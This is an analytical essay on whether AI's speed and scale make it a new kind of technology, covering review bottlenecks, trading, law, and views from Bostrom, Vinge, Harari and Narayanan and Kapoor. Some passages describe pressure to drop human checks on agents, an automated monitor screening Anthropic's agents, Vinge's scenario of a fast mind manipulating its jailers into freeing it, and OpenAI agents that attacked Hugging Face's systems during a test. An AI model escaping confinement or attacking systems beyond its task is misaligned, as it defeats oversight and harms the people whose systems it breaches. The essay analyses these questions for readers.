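Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 over ten business days to judge whether AI had dramatically accelerated the company's research, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. METR was not paid, but Anthropic could review and edit its summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* criticised an earlier assessment by Anthropic, partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating it completely. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, considers the existing evidence too limited to measure or forecast the automation of AI research. According to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures from inside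 the company.

### Pressure to remove the person

Bottlenecks offer less protection if people can remove them, and a faster machine gives people more reason to. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, including five for a person to check the result. If AI does the rest 50 times as fast, that part falls from 95 minutes to 1.9, and the check grows from 5% of the total time to 72%. Skipping the check would then make the job 3.6 times as fast, even though the check is as useful as before.

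Sandberg points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of any exchange, so fast systems may come to deal mostly with one another. Engineers already design programs to call on slow components as rarely as possible, and organisations tend to sideline people who respond slowly. He describes drone pilots as the slowest part of their system. They need time to act responsibly, but their superiors may blame them both for being slow and for a bad strike.

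Some of the evidence fits this. At the software company that doubled its output, people came to review a smaller share of the changes. The automated monitor that screens Anthropic's agents usually takes seconds to check an action, according to Mint, and it blocked about one in 47,000 actions in August 2026. Spending ten seconds on each of that month's billion decisions would have taken people 2.8 million hours, the work of about 17,000 full-time reviewers. Anthropic could not have run its agents at this scale with a person approving each action.

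People are still involved in the rest of the process, and Anthropic's staff still choose most of the goals. In an experiment Anthropic published in April, agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak and a strong result on a research problem, compared with 23% for two researchers who worked on it for about a week. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. So far, companies have mostly stopped having people approve individual steps, where people were slowest relative to the machine, and kept them where AI's judgement is still worse than theirs.

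### Work with few physical steps

Purely digital activities should speed up most, because they have no cells to grow or heavy parts to move. Trading comes closest to being purely digital. Its remaining physical delay is mainly the travel time of signals, and traders who add a human check lose out to faster competitors. Sandberg reports that oil prices jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military posted a tweet recalling the Yom Kippur war of 40 years earlier. A person could have checked the date in seconds, but a trader who waited would have bought after the price had risen. American share trades still settle one business day after they are made, which leaves some time to correct mistakes.

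Software still depends on people at several stages, as the release figures show, and it also has physical limits. GitHub handled about a billion commits in all of 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, and its staff were struggling to add enough capacity. Anthropic expects that if AI research became fully automatic, the pace of research would depend on computing power or on how fast AI found more efficient methods. More computing power requires chips and electricity, so factories and power grids could hold back research even if it no longer depended on people.

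Computer attacks are more worrying, because the slow steps fall mainly on the defenders. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a programme to find flaws in important software, Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious ones. Anthropic says the bottleneck has already moved from finding flaws to repairing them. Someone has to write and test each repair, and then the owner of every affected computer has to install it. A hospital may have to wait for a night when the system can go offline. An attacker needs only one unrepaired computer and doesn't need anyone's permission. Attacks still take time. OpenAI's agents needed days to get into Hugging Face's systems, but a defender who needs two weeks to install a repair would be too late even against an attack that slow.

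## Whether speed and volume make AI a different kind of technology

People have built machines faster than themselves for centuries, so speed alone can't make AI a different kind of technology. One test is whether the methods that controlled earlier machines still work. If a supervisor only needs to strengthen them, for example with tighter limits or extra reviewers, AI differs in degree. If they fail no matter how much she strengthens them, it is reasonable to call AI different in kind.

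Writers who think AI is a different kind of technology give several reasons. Some argue that a large enough gap in speed is itself a difference in kind, and others that speed makes new activities possible. A third group thinks AI is new because it combines speed with open-ended judgement. Others argue that a decision can become morally different when a machine makes it instantly. These claims rest on different evidence, and a reader can accept one without the others.

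### People who look like plants

In 2022 Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, recommended explaining the danger of AI with a slow-motion film in which people at a railway station barely move. Critch asks the viewer to imagine AI systems all over the world that act ten million times as fast as people. People would seem nearly stationary to such systems, like plants, and might get as little consideration.

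Critch tried the argument on about 30 people and showed the film to half of them. He thought the viewers spent considerably more time working out for themselves how things could go wrong. This is informal evidence that the film is persuasive, but it doesn't support the figure of ten million, which comes from comparing transistors with neurons.

One reader calculated that the film slows events by a factor of about 26, because the camera took 1,300 frames a second and the film plays at 50. At a factor of ten million, one second would last 116 days. The large language models that Artificial Analysis timed in November 2026 wrote 19 to 36 times as fast as an expert typist, so the film happens to give a fair picture of how fast today's AI writes, excluding the minutes it may spend reasoning first.

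Other readers objected that faster thinking does not make the physical world faster. A drone that flew 100 times as fast would need 10,000 times the energy, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. An AI system that depends on people must also wait for them. One reply was that this delay gives an advantage to systems that don't need people, so the delay may not last.

One suggested attack that only a fast AI could carry out is to telephone thousands of people at once, giving each full attention and considering every sentence from several angles before speaking. The danger is plausible, but it requires many copies of the system and a speed advantage of perhaps a thousand times, not ten million. It also requires a model that can reason at length within the fifth of a second that people usually leave between turns, which current models can't do.

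Critical Legal Thinking's *Speed Limit* (2025) argues that people usually measure AI's speed against the speed of calculation. For a supervisor, the relevant comparison is between her own delay in responding and the time an error takes to double. A small difference in that delay can become a difference in kind. If an error doubles every minute and she corrects it in proportion to its size, she can keep it under control with a delay of 80 seconds but not with one of 90, however strong her corrections are.

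Critch is therefore right that enough speed can change the nature of a problem, but the threshold depends on the process and may be low. Engineers can calculate it for a stick or a sheet of plywood. Nobody has measured in general how quickly AI systems' errors double, so nobody knows how many are past the threshold.

### Faster minds and better minds

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* introduced the usual term, speed superintelligence, for a system that can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. The 2024 blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces his main example, a computer simulation of a whole brain. A simulation running 10,000 times as fast as the original brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times the speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working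 day.

Most of this arithmetic holds. A person needs about 5.6 hours to read an 80,000-word book, which the simulation would finish in two seconds. A four-hour afternoon would give it the equivalent of 4.6 years to write the thesis. A dropped teacup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one metre, which would be 75 minutes for the simulation, not the several hours Bostrom gives.

A mind much faster than a human's would find the outside world very slow. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, summarises his suggestion that such a mind might partly avoid this by being tiny or by working in a virtual world.

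Today's models match Bostrom's example in reading speed. At the speeds Epoch AI measured, GPT-6.1 Sol could begin answering a question about an 80,000-word book after about three seconds. But it writes only 21 to 28 times as fast as a typist. Bostrom's definition assumes that every ability speeds up equally, as in a simulated brain. Nobody has simulated a human brain, and language models exceed human speed by far more in some abilities than in others.

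A fast mind might also be hard to confine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. The prisoner could plan for ten years while about five minutes passed for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of "helpful advice" that incidentally set him free.

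Yet Vinge called this only "weak superhumanity". He doubted that a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog. "Strong superhumanity" would need a better mind as well as a faster one. In 2009, Bostrom similarly wrote on the discussion site Edge that better designs and learning methods may matter even more than processing power and memory.

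People, unlike dogs, can follow written instructions, so with enough time and paper a person could carry out any computer program by hand. A possible reply to Vinge is that a machine can therefore do nothing, in principle, that a person couldn't do more slowly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro performs about 98 billion operations for each token. At ten seconds per operation, a person would need about 31,000 years to produce one token, and she wouldn't have to understand what she was doing. The ability would come from the program, so the example supports Vinge's view that speed only helps a mind that can use it.

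Current models can make some use of extra time. GPT-6 Astra, for instance, scores higher on general ability when it reasons for minutes instead of seconds. A faster model could do the same reasoning in less time, but no test shows that speed alone would let it reach a level of ability that a slower copy could never reach.

### Activities that only speed makes possible

It is easier to test the claim that a machine enables new activities once it crosses a particular threshold. *Where AI Provides Value* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) lists four advantages that AI can have over people, even when its work is no better. The first is speed, as in sharpening video while somebody watches it, and the second is scale, as in choosing advertisements for every user of every website. The third is scope, the ability to do more kinds of work than any one person can, and the fourth is sophistication, the ability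 to consider more factors at once.

These advantages matter only where people's limits are holding the work back. Schneier and Sanders think automatic suggestions in text messages annoy people because the suggestions save little time and make the message less sincere. But when AI removes a bottleneck, the task itself may change. Schneier and Sanders call this a "phase shift", in which changes of degree become changes in kind. Their main example is high-frequency trading, which they consider a fundamentally different kind of trading, not just a faster one.

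Market data partly support the view that speed makes AI a different kind of technology. Price differences between the E-mini and its matching fund eventually lasted only milliseconds, too short for anyone to profit from them by hand, and firms built strategies around being microseconds faster than their rivals. But merchants had always tried to profit by getting the news first, and many of the fastest programs followed simple rules. So although trading is good evidence that speed can create a new activity, it is weak evidence that AI is unlike earlier automation. Old methods of control also still worked to some extent, since a limit on orders could have saved Knight Capital.

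Law has similar thresholds, because lawmakers often rely on something being slow or expensive without writing that into the rule. Chesterman (2020), in *Move Fast and Break Things*, describes the "practical obscurity" of paper records such as divorce papers, which were legally public but which an employer was unlikely to find in a government office. Once officials put such papers online in searchable form, that protection disappeared, even though the papers' legal status had not changed.

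The US Supreme Court relied on this idea in 1989, when it ruled that the FBI could withhold a person's criminal record from journalists even though each entry was public somewhere. Suppose a courthouse holds 100,000 paper files and a clerk needs five minutes to fetch and check each one. Finding every mention of a person could take the clerk four working years, whereas a database search takes about a second.

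Ordinary databases crossed that threshold long before language models. AI may cross another, because it can search for things that nobody has indexed. A person would need about 7,000 hours to read 10,000 files of 10,000 words each for signs of debt or illness. GPT-6.1 Sol could read the same text in about 36 minutes at the rate Epoch AI measured, though it would miss some cases and report others that don't exist.

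Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, also considers price-fixing. Competition law traditionally requires proof that companies agreed to keep prices high. If a petrol station gains 100 extra customers an hour by undercutting its rival, and the rival takes a day to match the price, the station gains 2,400 customers. If the rival's software matches it within a minute, the station gains fewer than two and has little reason to cut its price. Prices can then stay high without any agreement.

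There is some evidence that this happens. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two competing stations, profit margins rose only when both had adopted it. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from how their prices changed, so they may have misclassified some.

Chesterman considers many of these problems practical rather than conceptual, and attributes them to the speed of data processing rather than to intelligence. But he doubts that circuit breakers and similar delays will deal with all of them. Kaminski (2023) describes a more general process, in which technology changes the situation lawmakers had in mind and so upsets the balance they intended. Her account fits paper records well and also explains why such problems need not be unique to AI. Lawmakers can respond by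 writing the lost protection into the rule, for instance by restricting who may search the records.

### Speed combined with open-ended judgement

In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is different because it can make decisions and produce ideas by itself, not because it works fast. A printing press can't choose which books to print, and an atomic bomb can't choose a target. Harari therefore calls AI an agent rather than a tool. Vinge had made a related point about a machine far more intelligent than people. He thought it would not be their tool, just as people are not the tools of rabbits.

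One of Harari's examples is Facebook's role in Myanmar in 2016 and 2017. The company set its algorithms to increase the time people spent on the site, and the algorithms learned to promote hateful posts about the Rohingya minority. Samuel's reply to Wiener would apply here, because the algorithms had no will and were optimizing for a goal that people had set. But a supervisor still has to deal with choices that nobody made in advance, whether or not she calls the machine an agent.

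Control depends more on how much of the decision the designers leave open than on speed or volume. An airbag's designers leave open only whether the sensor readings meet a condition. A navigation program chooses the route, but the driver chooses the destination and can see where the car is going. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face chose many of their own intermediate steps, including how to communicate with one another.

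The range of tasks AI can do is the strongest reason to think it is a different kind of technology. People usually control fast machines by setting limits in advance, but this works less well for a machine that can do almost any office task. Nobody can list every harmful way of doing such tasks, and broad limits, such as a spending cap, also block useful work.

The argument needs two premises, that AI is fast and that it exercises open-ended judgement. Both are true of some systems, but the tests show a trade-off between them. Trading programs and anti-missile guns respond in a fraction of a second by following fairly narrow rules. Claude Opus 5.5 can handle a huge range of questions but may reason for ten minutes before answering. AI with open-ended judgement is faster than a person doing the same work, though usually slower than a reflex.

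Much of AI's advantage comes from running many copies at once. At their peak, the 64 copies of Claude that translated Bun each wrote about 20 lines a minute, which is only two and a half to four times as fast as one person could review. Running 64 copies multiplied that gap by 64. For this kind of work, concern about volume is better supported by measurements than concern about speed.

The argument in *Genesis* (2024), by the former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and the technology executives Craig Mundie and Eric Schmidt, relies more on raw speed. They write that the average AI supercomputer is already 120 million times faster than the human brain. They worry that people will come to depend on conclusions whose reasoning they can't follow.

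That figure is hard to justify. In a 2020 report, Joseph Carlsmith collected estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain, most of them between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. When *Genesis* came out, the fastest publicly ranked supercomputer, El Capitan in California, performed about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, which is between 17 and 170,000 times those estimates. With the less precise arithmetic that AI uses, El Capitan is about ten times as fast, which raises the upper figure to 1.7 million.

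The figure of 120 million may instead compare how fast chips and neurons switch, which does not measure thinking. Measured in bits of output, an agent that writes 80 tokens a second is only about 30 times as fast as a person. The worry about unexplained conclusions would apply at either speed, because people can also be unable to follow a slow machine.

### The time a judgement needs

In *Decision Time*, the philosopher of technology Susser (2022) focuses more on the people machines judge than on what machines can do. He separates four features of an automated decision: how long it takes, when it happens, how often it recurs and how people experience it.

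A decision can be too quick because the relevant facts don't exist yet. Susser imagines an online message in which someone threatens to kill a friend. Later messages might reveal that the friend had lured the sender to a surprise party. In that case, a program that deleted the threat immediately would be wrong, and more computing power would not help, because the explanation came later. Waiting is also risky, since some threats are real.

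The timing of a decision affects people's freedom to break a rule. A speed camera leads to a fine after an offence, whereas a car that won't start for a drunk driver prevents one. Prevention is often better, but it leaves no room for the exceptions that a judge or police officer might allow. Susser draws here on the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, who warned that perfect enforcement also makes mistakes in the rules harder to escape.

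Frequent checks can change the nature of an assessment, because each check is another chance to mark someone down by mistake. Credit bureaus once updated people's scores about once a month but now adjust them constantly. Suppose a system wrongly marks a person down in one check out of a thousand, and each error is independent. The chance of at least one error in a year is 1.2% with monthly checks and 99.98% with hourly checks. Real errors tend to repeat rather than occur independently, but more frequent checks still give people less time to correct an error before the next check.

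Quick decisions can also move work to appeals instead of saving it. Suppose staff spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 applications and get 50 wrong, and each mistake leads to an hour-long appeal, for a total of 217 hours. If a program decides instantly but gets 150 wrong, the appeals take 150 hours. The organisation saves 67 hours rather than the 167 that staff spent on the initial decisions. In practice, much of the remaining burden would fall on applicants who lack the time to appeal.

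Susser asks who gets slow decisions and who gets fast ones. Facebook gave some celebrities and politicians an extra human review before removing their posts, while ordinary users usually got a quicker process. Some American lenders installed devices that could disable a car as soon as its owner missed a payment. Most of these devices were in the cars of people with poor credit, while borrowers with better credit had more time to pay.

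He avoids saying that slower is always better. Defendants have a right to a speedy trial, and faster searches of legal documents may help them get one. His argument needs evidence that automation takes away time that a decision deserves. It also needs a moral judgement about how much time that is, which measurement can't settle.

His examples make a good case that speed matters morally, but they don't show that AI is a different kind of technology. A device that disables a car needs hardly any intelligence, and Cigna's doctors used what the company called a simple sorting tool to sign refusals in 1.2 seconds each. The people who run such systems can usually slow them down, for example by waiting a day before a penalty takes effect.

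### Telegraphs and the first computers

Computers had a large speed advantage over people long before language models. ENIAC, an American computer completed in 1945, could calculate the path of an artillery shell in about 30 seconds, while a person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours. ENIAC was therefore about 2,400 times as fast, a much greater lead than language models have over typists. A large speed advantage alone therefore does not make AI a different kind of technology from earlier computers.

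The telegraph made decisions harder to supervise, even though people still made them. In November 1861, during the American Civil War, a US warship stopped the British steamer *Trent* and seized two Confederate envoys. The news took 19 days to reach London because the first transatlantic cable had failed in 1858. Some historians think the slow messages gave both governments time to calm down and avoid a war. After a lasting cable opened in 1866, ministers could no longer count on such a delay.

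These examples count heavily against the idea that AI is different simply because it is faster than people, but much less against Harari's argument. ENIAC's operators specified each calculation, and a telegraph clerk's machine did not decide what to write. A governor adjusts an engine faster than the engine's owner could, but only by opening or closing a valve.

### The older dispute about computers

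Philosophers had much the same argument about ordinary computers. In his 1985 article "What Is Computer Ethics?", James Moor argued that computers were revolutionary because they are "logically malleable", meaning that people can make them do any activity they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps between them. Computers therefore let people do things for which no rules exist, and Moor called these gaps in the rules policy vacuums. He added that people often can't fill a gap straight away, because they first have to work out what kind of thing they are dealing with.

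Moor also worried about calculations too large for anyone to inspect. In 1976 two mathematicians used over 1,000 hours of computer time to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Nobody could check all the work by hand, so others had to decide when to trust a computer. Readers of AI-written proofs now have the same problem on a larger scale, although proof-checking programs have made it easier.

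In 1996, Walter Maner went further and argued that some ethical problems are unique to computers because they depend on properties that no other machine has. These included speed, cheapness, complexity and the ability to make exact copies. His test was whether anyone could find a satisfactory comparison outside computing. If nobody could, people would have to discover new moral principles or new ways of applying old ones. Hinton's more recent argument about digital copies that share what they learn resembles Maner's point about copying.

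Critics replied that the problems were familiar ones in a new form. The philosopher Deborah Johnson compared them to new species of an existing genus. In her view, copying software raises an old question about property in a slightly different way. The computer scientist Donn Gotterbarn pointed out that the printing press changed society enormously without producing a separate ethics of printing.

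In 2002, Herman Tavani pointed out that a technology's unique features don't prove that it raises unique ethical problems, because an old principle may cover the new case. The same objection applies to arguments about AI. No earlier machine could read a million tokens in seconds, but the resulting harm may still be a breach of privacy, which the law has dealt with before.

Tavani's point is less reassuring for supervision than for ethics. A supervisor can use an old principle to decide what she ought to prevent, but she also needs a method of preventing it that works in the time available. A court can apply the ordinary law of negligence to an AI agent that deletes a hospital's records, but the ruling won't restore them. Moor's more modest claim has held up best, since it requires only that existing rules lag behind computers for a while.

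### AI as normal technology

The leading recent case against treating AI as exceptional is "AI as Normal Technology", an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They object to treating AI like a separate species (extract in Berkman Klein Center, 2025), but they still consider it important, comparing it to technologies such as electricity and the internet.

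The essay *AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the products people build with it and from the spread of those products. In slides based on the essay, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. People then adopt the product, and may eventually change how they work to suit it. Fast progress in models doesn't necessarily speed up the later stages, and a model's test scores don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

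Electricity is their main precedent. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains took decades, because owners first had to give each machine its own motor, rearrange their buildings and retrain their workers. O'Reilly, a technology publisher, also concludes from a conversation with Narayanan that adoption sets the pace of technological change and that people's need to adapt limits that pace.

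Medicine fits this pattern so far. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon do better. According to Prospect, a British magazine, the Mayo Clinic now uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology, but has 55% more radiologists than in 2016. The gap Demirer and colleagues measured between code written and software released also supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view.

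They therefore want governments to strengthen society's ability to withstand many kinds of failure, rather than design laws around a superintelligence that may never exist. According to a review of their work in the law journal Jotwell, they think laws aimed at catastrophic AI would be premature and solve the wrong problems. They compare such laws to an attempt to regulate industrial society at the start of the Industrial Revolution.

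They also do not accept that a faster or more capable machine must escape control. They expect people's work to consist increasingly of specifying what AI should do, monitoring it and limiting what it can reach. Engineers already keep many powerful machines safe without being able to outperform them. This is a modern version of the governor argument, and it is persuasive wherever people have time to find out what goes wrong and improve the limits.

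Critics have disputed calling AI a normal technology. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the LessWrong forum, accepts that test scores can mislead and that safety-critical industries adopt AI slowly, but argues that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has. This objection concerns the size of AI's effects, and Narayanan and Kapoor already allow for very large ones. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reply that a normal technology does not have to be mundane or predictable, and contrast their view with AI 2027, a scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development.

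A more serious difficulty is that slow adoption does not limit every kind of harm. Averages for the whole economy are a poor guide to a single fast failure. Hospitals may take twenty years to reorganise around AI, but one company can run thousands of agents tomorrow. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so the attack did not depend on anyone outside OpenAI adopting them.

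Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the attack took days and that OpenAI ignored several warnings. Ordinary security measures might well have stopped it, which would make it an example of a normal technology managed badly. Stronger evidence against their view would be agents causing serious harm faster than anyone could respond, despite good security and attentive staff.

The phrase "normal technology" also covers a wide range of futures. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, an Effective Altruism Forum discussion, had understood "normal" to mean something like a smartphone or autocorrect, but thinks Narayanan expects a gradual path to systems that could run a whole company without human input. If the label can include such systems, the disagreement is largely about how quickly they arrive and whether people can correct mistakes along the way.

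According to the same discussion, Narayanan would revise his view significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special setup in 2025 or 2026. The evidence from late 2026 is mixed. Agents do much of the programming at some companies, but the models that Epoch AI tried on its staff's work still fell short of an employee's standard.
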